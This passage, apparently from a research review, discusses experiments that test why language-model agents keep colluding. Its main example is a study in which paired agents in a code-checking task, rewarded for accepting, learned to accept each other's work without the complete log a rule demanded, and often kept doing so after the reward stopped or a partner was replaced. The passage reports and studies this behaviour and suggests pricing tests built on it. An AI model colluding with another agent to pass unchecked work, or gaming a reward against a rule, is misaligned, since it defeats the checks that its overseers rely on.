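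In the worked market, a researcher can't force a seller to raise its bid when both sellers are at the ceiling, so the test would have to start from a lower tie. Suppose A and B have settled at 8 and the researcher makes A bid 10 for one round. If B then bids 9, that is its best reply. If B bids 10, it may be copying A or accepting an invitation to raise prices. A bid of 5 would suggest that B responds to any disturbance with a price war.

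### Replacing a seller or wiping its memory

Another kind of intervention changes the sellers rather than their prices. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saved the full history of pairs of language-model agents at the moment their collusion had formed, then continued each history under several different changes. The main setting is a code-checking task rather than a market. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange messages of up to 200 characters, and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule forbids accepting work without its complete log, which never fits into the messages, but the reward favours accepting. Collusion here means that both agents accept anyway.

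Cahyono used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The first three rows of the table give the share of episodes in which both agents accepted. The last two rows give the share of each agent's verdicts that were acceptances.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
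| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one: remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one: newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining agent often kept breaking the rule even when it got no reward and its partner followed the rule. Cahyono concludes that the agent had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever its partner was. This is closer to a learned habit than to enforcement, the two explanations of high prices.

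Replacing agents was less effective while the reward continued. Within five episodes, collusion returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs that kept one original agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always colluded within that time, so keeping an original agent could not raise the rate.

These results may not carry over to pricing, where a seller that keeps its price high loses sales to a cheaper newcomer. Suppose a fresh seller replaced B and bid 6. A would earn nothing by staying at 10, so if it stayed there anyway, that would be good evidence of habit. A collapse of the high price would be harder to interpret. Cahyono notes that Q-learners stop colluding with a new rival because each has fitted its strategy to the old one. Sellers that reached 10 by trial and error could stop bidding it for the same reason.

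Cahyono also piloted two markets, a Bertrand duopoly and a double auction in which sellers could talk. Neither gave a usable test because new sellers did not start from competitive prices, so a high price after the intervention could have been left over from the earlier collusion or could have been where new sellers start. Lee's Gemini sellers, which always opened at 3.00, would cause the same problem.

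Wiping both sellers' memory can still be informative in such a market. If A and B return to 10 at once, their price does not depend on their past interaction, so a fixed disposition is the likely cause. If the price falls, a fixed disposition is a poor explanation, but the test cannot distinguish exploration from deterrence, because the wipe erases the memory of both the profits that an exploring seller relies on and the reactions that a deterred seller fears.

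After the reward silently ended, agents that kept their full memory colluded at rates of 78% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek. Removing past messages lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini, but DeepSeek stayed at 100%. Removing the agents' private reflections made little difference, with rates of 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for Gemini and 90% for DeepSeek.

In a pricing experiment, a researcher could edit the history instead of deleting it. Suppose the edited record shows that A once bid 9 and earned 5, and that B then bid 5 for three rounds while A bid 10 and earned nothing. A seller that judges each bid by its average profit would now prefer 9, because 9 has earned 5 and the average for 10 has fallen, but a seller that takes B's reaction into account would stay at 10.
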